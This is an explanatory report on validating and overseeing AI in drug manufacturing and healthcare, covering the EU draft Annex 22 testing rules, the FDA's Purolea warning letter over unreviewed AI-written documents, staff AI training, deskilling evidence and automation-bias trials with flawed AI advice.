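A model can score well on vials it saw in training without having learned to inspect new ones. Under the draft, the plant should either collect its test data after training is finished or set the data aside before training begins. The developers should never have access to the test data, and nobody should keep copies outside the controlled store. The vials themselves should also be different in training and testing. Inspection departments often keep a kit of defective vials for years, and if they train the model on the kit and test it with new photographs of the same vials,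 it may pass by recognising a scratch it saw in training rather than by detecting a crack.

A small company may have only two or three people who understand the model. If it can't separate the people who train the model from those with access to the test data, the draft lets someone who may have seen that data work on training, provided they do so alongside a colleague who hasn't.

The plant also has to record how many times it has used the test data, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If it tries five models that each catch only 90% of cracks, testing each on 29 new cracked vials, there is about a 21% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. If it reuses the same 29 vials, developers can also learn which ones the last version missed and adjust the next version to catch those particular vials.

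The labels also need to be checked by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. If a test allows no misses, one good vial mislabelled as cracked is enough to fail a camera that classifies every vial correctly. The drafters advise against using generative AI to make test images or labels, and a plant that uses it must fully justify doing so.

Before the test, the plant approves a plan that sets out the metrics, how to calculate them, the pass marks and each step of the test. If the plant later departs from the plan, misses a pass mark or leaves out any test data, it has to investigate and justify that.

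### Feature review and the "undecided" output

A camera can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose technicians put an ink mark on each cracked vial to find it again. The camera might learn to reject vials with ink marks, score 100% in the test and then miss most of the cracks in production. To catch this, the plant has to record which features of each image contributed to the result, for example with a heat map that highlights the most influential parts of the image. Someone then reviews these features before the plant approves the test results. A heat map centred on the ink mark would reveal the problem. One centred on the crack is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the camera will recognise a crack of a different shape.

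If the model produces a confidence score for each classification, the plant should also log the score and set a threshold for it. The draft suggests that the plant consider having the model flag a vial as "undecided" when confidence is very low. Staff then need a procedure for handling these vials, usually by sending them to a trained inspector.

Letting the camera mark vials as undecided complicates the pass mark. Suppose the camera rejects 90 of 100 cracked vials, marks eight as undecided and passes two. If inspectors then catch six of the eight, the camera and inspectors together catch 96%, while the camera alone catches 90%. The test plan should specify which figure has to reach the pass mark. It also has to account for labour, because if the camera is undecided about 1% of vials, people must inspect 1,000 by hand in a batch of 100,000.

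The threshold helps only if the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. If a model was not trained on a certain kind of defect, it may pass a defective vial with such high confidence that no threshold would send the vial to an inspector. This is one reason to spend so much effort on listing rare inputs at the start.

### Changes after approval

A plant qualifies a model, the machine it runs on and the process around them as they were on the day of the test. Under the draft, it should put all of these under change control, so that staff document any later change and assess whether the model needs a new test. The rule also covers the objects the model examines. If the plant starts buying vials from a third glass supplier, it has to consider retesting the camera even if the software hasn't changed. If it decides not to retest, it has to justify that decision fully.

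The plant also needs a way to detect unauthorised changes to the model. It should regularly monitor the model's accuracy and its inputs. A fading lamp, for instance, makes the images darker, and a check on average brightness might reveal this weeks before anyone notices that the camera is missing more particles.

### Less testing of the model, more monitoring of the person

Sometimes a plant can't test a model fully. If it has only ten examples of a rare defect and the model catches all ten, the plant can be 95% confident only that the model catches more than about 74% of such defects. The draft allows less testing if the model gives advice and a person makes the decision, known as a human in the loop. The plant then has to write the person's responsibility into the description of intended use and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". It also has to keep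 records of the human review. Depending on how critical the process is and how far the plant has tested the model, a person may have to review every output.

Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, calls this a trade and thinks monitoring the person is the harder part. Most teams he has seen have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. The trade also suits some tasks better than others. A quality officer can reasonably read every deviation a model has classified, but inspectors can't recheck every vial on a fast filling line.

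Reading every output may still not be enough to catch a model's errors. Bhandari describes a European drug company whose AI tool read reports of deviations and proposed a risk level for each, which the quality team then approved. Each classification looked reasonable on its own. But when the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site low or medium risk, including some that should have been high. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, and this site did packaging. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the model rated the event low risk, or medium at most.

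Testing the tool separately for each site would probably have revealed this before it went into use. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on. A consultant described this single case without giving figures, but it shows why a plant has to monitor results as a whole as well as have people approve each one.

### The dispute over generative and adaptive models

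The draft bars three kinds of model from critical uses: models that keep learning, models that may give different outputs for the same input, and generative AI, including language models. If a camera keeps learning after every batch, a test on 29 cracked vials soon stops being evidence about the camera in use. Drift can affect a fixed model too, but the plant can retrain it, test the new version and put it into service under change control.

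For language models, the inspectors' stated reason is that the models may not give the same output each time. EMA raised wider concerns in its 2026 questions to experts, listed in *Good manufacturing practice* (2026). It asked how reliably guardrails (automatic checks that block or catch bad outputs) can stop invented data and wrong recommendations, and what happens to a guardrail when the underlying model changes. It also asked about uses in which errors are hard to detect but could seriously harm a patient, and about guardrails run by an outside company that the manufacturer doesn't control.

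Drapeau thinks the ban may not survive, but gives good reasons why the draft's controls fit language models badly. A manufacturer that can't inspect the training data can't show that its test cases were absent from it. Asking the model to explain an answer produces more generated text, which may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer. The probability that a model assigns to its words is not the probability that they are true, so an "undecided" threshold could let fluent mistakes through. A vendor that hosts the model may change it without the manufacturer noticing.

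Repeatability is arguably the smallest of these problems. A company could come close to meeting the draft's conditions by running a fixed language model on its own servers with random sampling switched off, but the draft would still exclude the model by name. The company would still lack independent test data and a dependable measure of confidence, so the exclusion may be reasonable even though the stated reason is weak.

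Industry wants the rule to depend on risk rather than on the type of model. At a meeting in February 2026, trade associations asked for more flexibility, so that language models could be allowed in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework (EMA, 2026). In *European GMP Regulations*, Paris (2026) reports from an industry conference in April that many respondents to the consultation also opposed a categorical ban. They wanted the rules to depend on how critical the task is, what the model is for, and how well the plant controls and oversees it.

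There is a decent case for this, because GMP has always managed variable processes, including people, whose answers also vary from day to day. The task also matters a great deal. Drapeau contrasts a model that finds and summarises similar past deviations for an investigator with one that determines the probable root cause. The same software might do both, but an investigator can check a summary against the original records fairly quickly, while checking a root cause may mean repeating the investigation.

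Industry's case is weakest in its evidence that guardrails work. Suppose an automatic check and a human reviewer would each catch 90% of a model's errors on their own. Together they catch 99% only if the errors the software misses are no harder than the others for a person to spot. That seems unlikely, because a plausible wrong number is difficult for both to detect. EMA asked the experts for validation data, stress tests and analyses of failures, which are needed to settle the point. It also asked whether some critical decisions would remain too risky under any combination of guardrails and oversight.

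EMA held its workshop on 30 June 2026, followed by a closed session of the drafting group on 1 July. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists six topics, all led by speakers from industry bodies: the European drug makers' federation EFPIA, the Parenteral Drug Association, and the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE). The speakers know the plants well, but the members of these bodies would also benefit from a looser rule. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that EMA is ready to reconsider, though he says this is his own inference. EMA had committed only to considering the consultation results and reporting on the experts' input.

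The draft annex drew about 1,300 comments, and its timetable has slipped. In February, EMA expected to publish the final version by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the inspectors to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of that year. By June, the plan was to publish in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), which also record a plan to align the annex with forthcoming general guidance on machine learning. A plant that qualifies a vial camera now can use the draft with some confidence, because the dispute is mostly about other kinds of model. It would be much riskier to build a critical process around a language model in the hope that the final annex drops the ban.

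### The rules that already apply

Existing GMP rules don't mention AI but are flexible enough to accommodate it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026). In the United States, the most important rule for AI is probably 21 CFR 211.22, which sets out the quality unit's duties. The unit approves or rejects materials and finished products, and reviews production records before a batch leaves the plant. It also approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It must have and follow its own written procedures. These duties apply regardless of who or what wrote a document, so a camera's test plan and a procedure drafted by a chatbot both need the unit's approval.

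FDA and EMA issued ten joint principles for AI in January 2026. They include a clear context of use, good data governance, performance assessment in proportion to risk, and management of the model throughout its life, according to EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. The principles cover production as well as development and aren't legally binding, according to Infor.pl's Polish article *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*. They are too general to determine how many vials a plant should test. ISPE also publishes a voluntary guide to AI in its GAMP series, which many plants use to validate computerised systems.

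FDA has been less categorical than the European draft. Drapeau writes that the agency's draft guidance of January 2025 proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use. When a company let AI write its production documents, FDA relied on existing rules and did not bar the company from using AI again.

### The Purolea letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drug products in Livonia, Michigan. FDA inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent the owner a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026. The letter appears to be the agency's first to explicitly address AI in drug manufacturing, according to BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*.

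Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the templates that staff follow and fill in for each batch. Purolea hadn't reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance with CGMP, and FDA cited this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which covers the approval of procedures and specifications.

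The investigators also found that Purolea had shipped products without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug that meets its specification. The company replied that it hadn't known the law required this because its AI agent had never told it. FDA described this as overreliance on AI.

The letter doesn't prohibit AI, but if Purolea resumes production and uses AI for CGMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. That requires the company to have a functioning quality unit, which it evidently lacked. The unit hadn't made sure that staff reviewed batch records before releasing products, or that the plant had adequate production controls.

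Most of the letter is about problems unrelated to AI. Investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading door that exposed manufacturing to the outdoors when it opened. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes. It didn't adequately test its ingredients, including some at risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere, and it relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable. FDA also classed two of its products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs. Purolea had stopped production by the time of the letter, but some of its products were still in distribution and had not expired. FDA asked how the company would verify that those products met their specifications.

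These violations make it hard to tell how much harm the AI did. A company that ignored filth and skipped microbial tests might well have shipped unvalidated products even if a person had written its documents, or if it had no documents at all. FDA also gives no example of a wrong number or a dangerous step in the AI-written records, and the public letter doesn't identify the agent the company used. James Boiani, a regulatory lawyer quoted by BioSpace, considers the letter a traditional enforcement action with heavy AI involvement, though he blames the problems on replacing people with software, a causal claim that the letter alone can't support.

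It does establish that FDA will hold a company responsible for what its AI leaves out as well as for what it writes. Omissions are also harder for a reviewer to catch. A quality officer can find a wrong limit by checking a specification line by line, but will notice a missing validation study only if they already know that the law requires one.

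## Training staff to work with AI

People who check an AI tool's work need to know the job first. Purolea's staff lacked knowledge of drug manufacturing, so a course on how language models work wouldn't have prevented the company's problems. Reviewers also need some training about AI, which comes in three kinds.

General AI literacy covers what most tools have in common: how a model learns from examples, why its output can be fluent but wrong, what sensitivity and positive predictive value mean, and which data staff may put into which program. Tool training covers one product in one workplace, including what it is for, how it is known to fail and what to do when it is wrong. In continuing practice, which starts once the tool is in use, staff get feedback on their responses to real outputs and review cases that went badly.

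| Staff | General literacy | Training on the tool | Continuing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | An hour or two, with the rules on chatbots | Full session, including cases where the tool is wrong | Feedback on their own responses, and some unaided work |
| Nurses | An hour or two, with the rules on chatbots | Full session, plus whom to call at night | Feedback on their ward's responses |
| Plant operators | Brief | What the machine can't handle, and when to stop the line | Repeat tests on vials with known defects |
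| Quality reviewers | Longer, with examples of invented and missing content | How the tool drafts or classifies, and where it has failed | Documents with planted mistakes |
| Committee members | Longest, with the statistics of testing | A demonstration | A yearly look at how the tools they approved have performed |

Committee members need the most general training because they judge many tools and rarely use any of them. Someone who approves a sepsis model should understand why a test with 50 true cases leaves a margin of error of 14 percentage points. For everyone else, training on the particular tool is probably more useful to the institution. A one-hour session on the sepsis alert for the 300 people who receive it takes 300 working hours, while a 20-hour literacy course for 1,000 clinicians takes 20,000, about what 11 full-time employees work in a year.

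### What the law requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as first passed, requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who operate or use AI systems have enough AI literacy. The level required depends on the person's experience and education, the setting, and the people on whom the organisation uses the system. The article sets no minimum hours, exam or certificate. It covers low-risk tools, such as note-drafting programs, as well as high-risk ones.

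The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act's training duty. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have moved the duty from organisations to the Commission and the member states, which would only have had to encourage training. Guides written before July 2026 describe the original article, so a hospital or plant should check its duty in the amended text of the Act. The Omnibus also postponed deployers' separate duty to have trained people oversee high-risk systems.

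In US drug plants, 21 CFR 211.25 requires everyone who makes, packs or holds a drug to have the education, training and experience to do their assigned work. The training must cover both their particular operations and current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). Qualified people must give the CGMP training on a continuing basis, often enough to keep staff familiar with the rules that apply to them. Supervisors must be qualified too, and the plant must have enough qualified people.

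The regulation doesn't mention AI, but it applies to anyone whose assigned work includes running a vial camera or reviewing an AI-written procedure. It is in some ways stricter than Article 4, because it ties training to a specific task. A record that an operator correctly handled a tray of vials the camera had marked "undecided" would be better evidence of training than an attendance sheet, which shows only that the operator was present. Draft Annex 22 would also have plants keep monitoring people in such roles after training.

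### An hour on the sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital is about to release the invented sepsis model. The trainer can spend the first ten minutes explaining to ward staff that about one alert in four is correct and that the model misses two in five patients with sepsis. These figures should come from the hospital's own silent run. They may be low. Sánchez reports that in the 2021 validation of a sepsis model already in use, the model caught 33% of cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

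Staff spend the next half hour on five patients, six minutes each. For each one, they read the chart and write down their own judgement before the trainer reveals the model's output. They then decide what to do and whom to call.

- A woman with pneumonia is getting worse, and the alert is correct.
- A man's fast pulse and low blood pressure set off the alert after an operation. He is bleeding, so the alert is wrong about sepsis, but he still needs help at once.
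- Another man has a fast pulse from pain. Someone examines him, finds no sign of infection, and records why they dismissed the alert.
- An 84-year-old woman is newly confused. She has no fever and takes a drug that slows her heart, so her score stays low, but she has sepsis.
- A patient's score hasn't changed for eight hours because laboratory results have stopped reaching the model.

The case of the woman with the low score is probably the most important, because no alert appears and staff have to act on their own suspicion. In the case of the patient with the frozen score, staff need to escalate the incident as well as care for the patient.

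Staff then spend ten minutes practising what to do when the model's output doesn't fit the patient. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of sepsis care, recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first, check systematically for contradictions, practise on deliberately wrong AI advice, and take a "diagnostic time-out" if the output conflicts with the patient's condition. During a time-out on a ward, two people could re-examine the patient, repeat the vital signs and check how old the model's data are, which should take no more than a few minutes.

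The session ends with two new cases that everyone answers alone. If 80 of 200 nurses miss the patient with the low score, the hospital can tell which part of the session to change. Two answers are too few to judge an individual nurse, who could get both right by luck.

Seeing so many failures in one hour could make staff distrust the tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes studies in which users' trust dropped sharply after they saw an AI system make errors, even though its performance stayed within expected limits. The trainer should explain that the cases were picked for teaching. One in five cases in the session is a missed sepsis, but in the invented hospital only 20 of the 880 patients the model doesn't flag have sepsis. The hospital can also check whether staff dismiss more correct alerts after the session than before it.

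A similar format is possible for students. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a medical school piloted a lecture for second-year students on what AI can and can't do, followed by an exercise with a chatbot.

### Two trials of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues ran two randomised trials with doctors in Pakistan who had all taken AI training. One trial measured how much a language model improved the doctors' performance, and the other measured how much their performance suffered when the model's advice was wrong.

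*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in which 60 doctors received training in using language models, and half then had access to one alongside their usual reference sources. The registry entry, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six written cases, and experts graded the reasoning. Among the 58 who finished, doctors with the model scored an average of 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so even trained users did not get its full benefit. The university, LUMS, says *Nature Health* has published the trial.

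This large gain comes from access to the model. Both groups had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether doctors without the training would have gained less.

Comparing the Pakistani trial with an older one can't show how much the training course contributed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors took no such course, and GPT-4 barely changed their scores. The Pakistani doctors gained much more, and training may have contributed. But they also had far more room to improve, since doctors without a model scored 42.6% in Pakistan and 74% in the older trial. The two trials also used different models in different countries.

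The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, is less comforting. It tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for six written cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

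Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the loss was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The right diagnosis came first in 90.5% of cases with good advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those three was probably larger than the average, at about 28 points if the other three were unaffected.

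The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, includes only those two groups, so again there is no untrained group for comparison. The doctors lost 14 points despite the course, so it didn't protect them completely. Untrained doctors might have lost 30 points, in which case the course helped a great deal, or they might have lost the same 14. A course could even do harm by making doctors more comfortable with the tool. Sánchez also points out that the trial neither measures the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

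A trial that measured this would not need to be large. Researchers could give the same flawed advice to trained and untrained doctors. If training halved the 14-point loss, and scores varied as much as they did in Pakistan, a trial with about 60 doctors would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the trained doctors might score higher only because they made better use of the correct advice. To separate that from resistance to errors, the trial would also need trained and untrained groups that received error-free advice. That would bring the total to about 240 doctors, which is still modest given how many hospitals now pay for AI courses.

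*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later randomised trial of 72 doctors who had already taken a course on AI. The doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A reminder at the moment of decision evidently helped these doctors, which suggests that the course had left considerable room for improvement.

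### Coaching on live alerts at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. In early 2025 it introduced AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and looks for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. The study is much closer to daily work than six written cases, and it includes the continuing practice that the Pakistani trials lack.

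AI Consult runs whenever the clinician moves on from an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It sends the text to GPT-4o with a summary of local guidelines and shows a green, yellow or red result. A green tick means no concern. Yellow is advice the clinician can ignore. A red result opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can still leave the decision unchanged. An earlier version ran only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

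Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last result for some part of the visit was still red. The tool also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have it, so Penda could calculate the same figure for them. In the first month, clinicians had been trained on the tool but not coached. At the start, clinicians left about 35% to 40% of visits in red whether or not they saw the tool's warnings.

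Penda reviewed the red alerts and found most of them sound. In March it began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues and branch managers explained the tool's strengths and limits and gave one-to-one help. Teaching sessions used real visits in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because a warning about a medicine is little use once the patient has collected it.

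The left-in-red rate dropped to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. Independent physicians, who didn't know which group a visit came from, rated a random sample of the notes for errors. The table shows how many fewer errors they found in the group with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | First month, no coaching | March and April, with coaching |
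|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% fewer (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% fewer (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% fewer (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% fewer (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% fewer (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% fewer (6.8 to 18.3) |

The coached period had one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits and one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18.

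Korom and colleagues reasonably treat the difference between the two periods as evidence for coaching, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Comparing the periods directly, using the published intervals, gives p-values of about 0.07 for treatment errors and 0.18 for diagnostic errors, so chance could explain either change. Only the change in history-taking errors passes the usual 5% threshold, at about 0.04. The tool also improved. During the first month Penda rewrote its prompts and fixed slow responses, and early on the red alerts didn't always appear. No group had the improved tool without the coaching, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the gain.

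The jump in clinicians' responses is hard to attribute to software alone, and the clinicians seem to have learned something. The share of visits in which the first result was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. The first result on treatment comes before the tool has given any advice on it, so the clinicians were apparently avoiding some mistakes unprompted. They may also have learned to write notes that avoided red results. By the end of the study their notes were typically about 600 characters long, against 490 in the other group. The raters also judged care from the notes, so better record-keeping could explain some of the apparent fall in errors.

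The coaching didn't have the same effect on everyone. The best tenth of clinicians went from leaving 20% of visits in red to none, while the tenth with the highest rates got worse again towards the end. A hospital that looks only at its average would miss this difference. Hospitals may need to ask staff who ignore a tool's warnings why they do so, since some may have good reasons.

Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If the average visit lengthened by the same amount, clinicians would spend about 57 more hours on every 1,000 visits.

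OpenAI made the model behind AI Consult, funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and chose the physicians who rated the notes. Several authors worked at OpenAI, and others worked for Penda, which had built the tool with its records vendor. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much these interests could bias the result, but an independent study would be very valuable. The raters agreed only moderately more often than chance would predict. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences rather than create false ones.

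### Losing the skill to work without AI

Staff can't check a tool for long if using it makes them worse at the task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "deskilling", where an experienced clinician loses a skill, from "never-skilling", where a trainee relies on AI before learning the skill.

The best-known evidence of deskilling is a Polish study of colonoscopy that Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared only procedures that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures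 before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

This observational study compared two periods, so the lower detection rate after exposure to AI could be due to something else that changed between them, such as the patients or the season. The researchers still found a lower rate after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. And doctors who had become used to the software might have paid less attention without it, rather than lost skill. That would still be a problem for patients, but it may be easier to reverse.

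Even if the effect is real, the centres could still have good reason to keep the software. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, similar software raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If those gains and the Polish loss both applied in one clinic, the clinic would find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than about 30% to 40% of procedures. The loss matters most when the software fails, or when a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it.

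Regular work without AI can help staff keep their skills, but if a colonoscopy clinic switched the software off for every tenth procedure, those patients would be less likely to have a growth found. Endoscopists can avoid this by practising on recorded videos with known adenomas. For the sepsis alert, nurses can write down their own judgement before they open the score, without added risk to the patient. In drug plants, inspectors can keep testing themselves by eye on a kit of defective vials even if a camera now does most of the inspection.

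A department that wants to detect a loss of skill has to pool its doctors' results. A single doctor would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies before the software arrived and as many afterwards for an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one. The 19 doctors in the Polish study averaged 76 each across both periods combined. Test sets with known answers need far fewer cases because every image or video can contain something to find. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology trainees scored 150 chest X-rays for lung damage without AI, with AI on request, and with AI built into the display. A department could repeat the unaided part every year to see whether scores decline.

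Never-skilling is harder to detect because a trainee has no earlier performance to compare against. Liu and colleagues recommend that trainees state their own reasoning before they see the AI's, as a supervision method called DEFT-AI requires. They also suggest giving medical students an AI-generated list of diagnoses in which some entries sound plausible but don't fit the patient's physiology, and having students present cases aloud so that teachers can hear how they reason. These ideas are sensible, but the Polish study tested none of them, so an institution that adopts them should still measure performance without AI.

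### Telling confidence from fewer errors

Institutions usually evaluate training with a quiz or questionnaire at the end. A quiz can show that nurses know the model misses two in five cases, and a questionnaire can show that they feel ready to use it, but neither shows what they do on a night shift when the model gives a low score to a patient who looks ill.

The Penda study measured clinicians' opinions, treatment errors and patient outcomes. Only 36 of the 57 clinicians replied to its survey, but every respondent who had used AI Consult said that it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Raters found about an eighth fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer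 than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. The clinicians' enthusiasm was therefore stronger evidence that they liked the tool than that it made patients healthier.

To evaluate training with more than questionnaires, a hospital can introduce the session ward by ward in random order, as it might the tool itself, and count how often staff take a particular action. Suppose staff examine the patient within an hour after 70% of correct sepsis alerts, and the hospital hopes training will raise this to 85%. It would need about 120 correct alerts on trained wards and 120 on untrained wards for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year and the invented model would see that many in about five months, though it would need more alerts if wards differed a lot.

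An evaluation of the training should also count responses to false alarms. If nurses examine more patients after every alert, right or wrong, the session has only made them more likely to follow the tool. They would show better judgement by reaching patients with sepsis sooner, including those the model never flagged, without giving antibiotics to more people who don't need them.

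## Checking AI output before acting on it

Even well-trained reviewers miss some errors, so human review is a control with its own error rate. Suppose a hospital's software drafts 1,000 notes a day and 50 of them contain an error that matters. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors, they correct 30 drafts and sign the other 20. A second reviewer who is just as good and works independently would catch 12 of those 20, so 8 would get through. But if the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first, all 20 get through.

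Two doctors from the same department probably fall somewhere in between, because they had similar training and look for similar things. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a doctor paired with a language model.

The invented 5% is not extreme. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences to find errors in AI-written notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. If such errors fall at random, a note of 20 sentences has about a 12% chance of containing at least one serious hallucination. A newer model did better on invention but not on omission. Grolleau and colleagues found hallucinations in 2 of 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and omissions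 in 25, according to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*

Reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But garbled words are much easier to spot than omissions.

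In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI drafts and found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked on that draft deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. With only six doctors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The audit also found six omissions, and when the same doctors wrote notes on those six patients by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing details weren't critical, but it also suggests that a doctor checking the draft would often fail to add them.

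### What wrong advice does to a reviewer

An AI's answer can change a reviewer's own, so the share of AI errors a reviewer catches isn't fixed. Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this, which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

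The AI was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment therefore shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work. In another experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A second reviewer should therefore reach their own verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

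AI software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A hospital that tested its readers only without the AI would therefore underestimate how many of these cancers they would miss when using it. The study was small and the test set contained unusually many errors, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

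Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test with 20 radiology residents in Turkey. ChatGPT wrote 15 fictional breast cases as text reports, and two radiologists checked them. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them.

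| Residents | Correct management, good estimate | Correct management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage, malignant cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced, malignant cases | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The early-stage residents were also more confident in the wrong estimates, with a median rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 1 among advanced residents. Each figure for malignant cases comes from only 25 answers, and the residents read descriptions rather than images. The simulation had no cases without an AI estimate, so it can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice rather than the loss of good advice.

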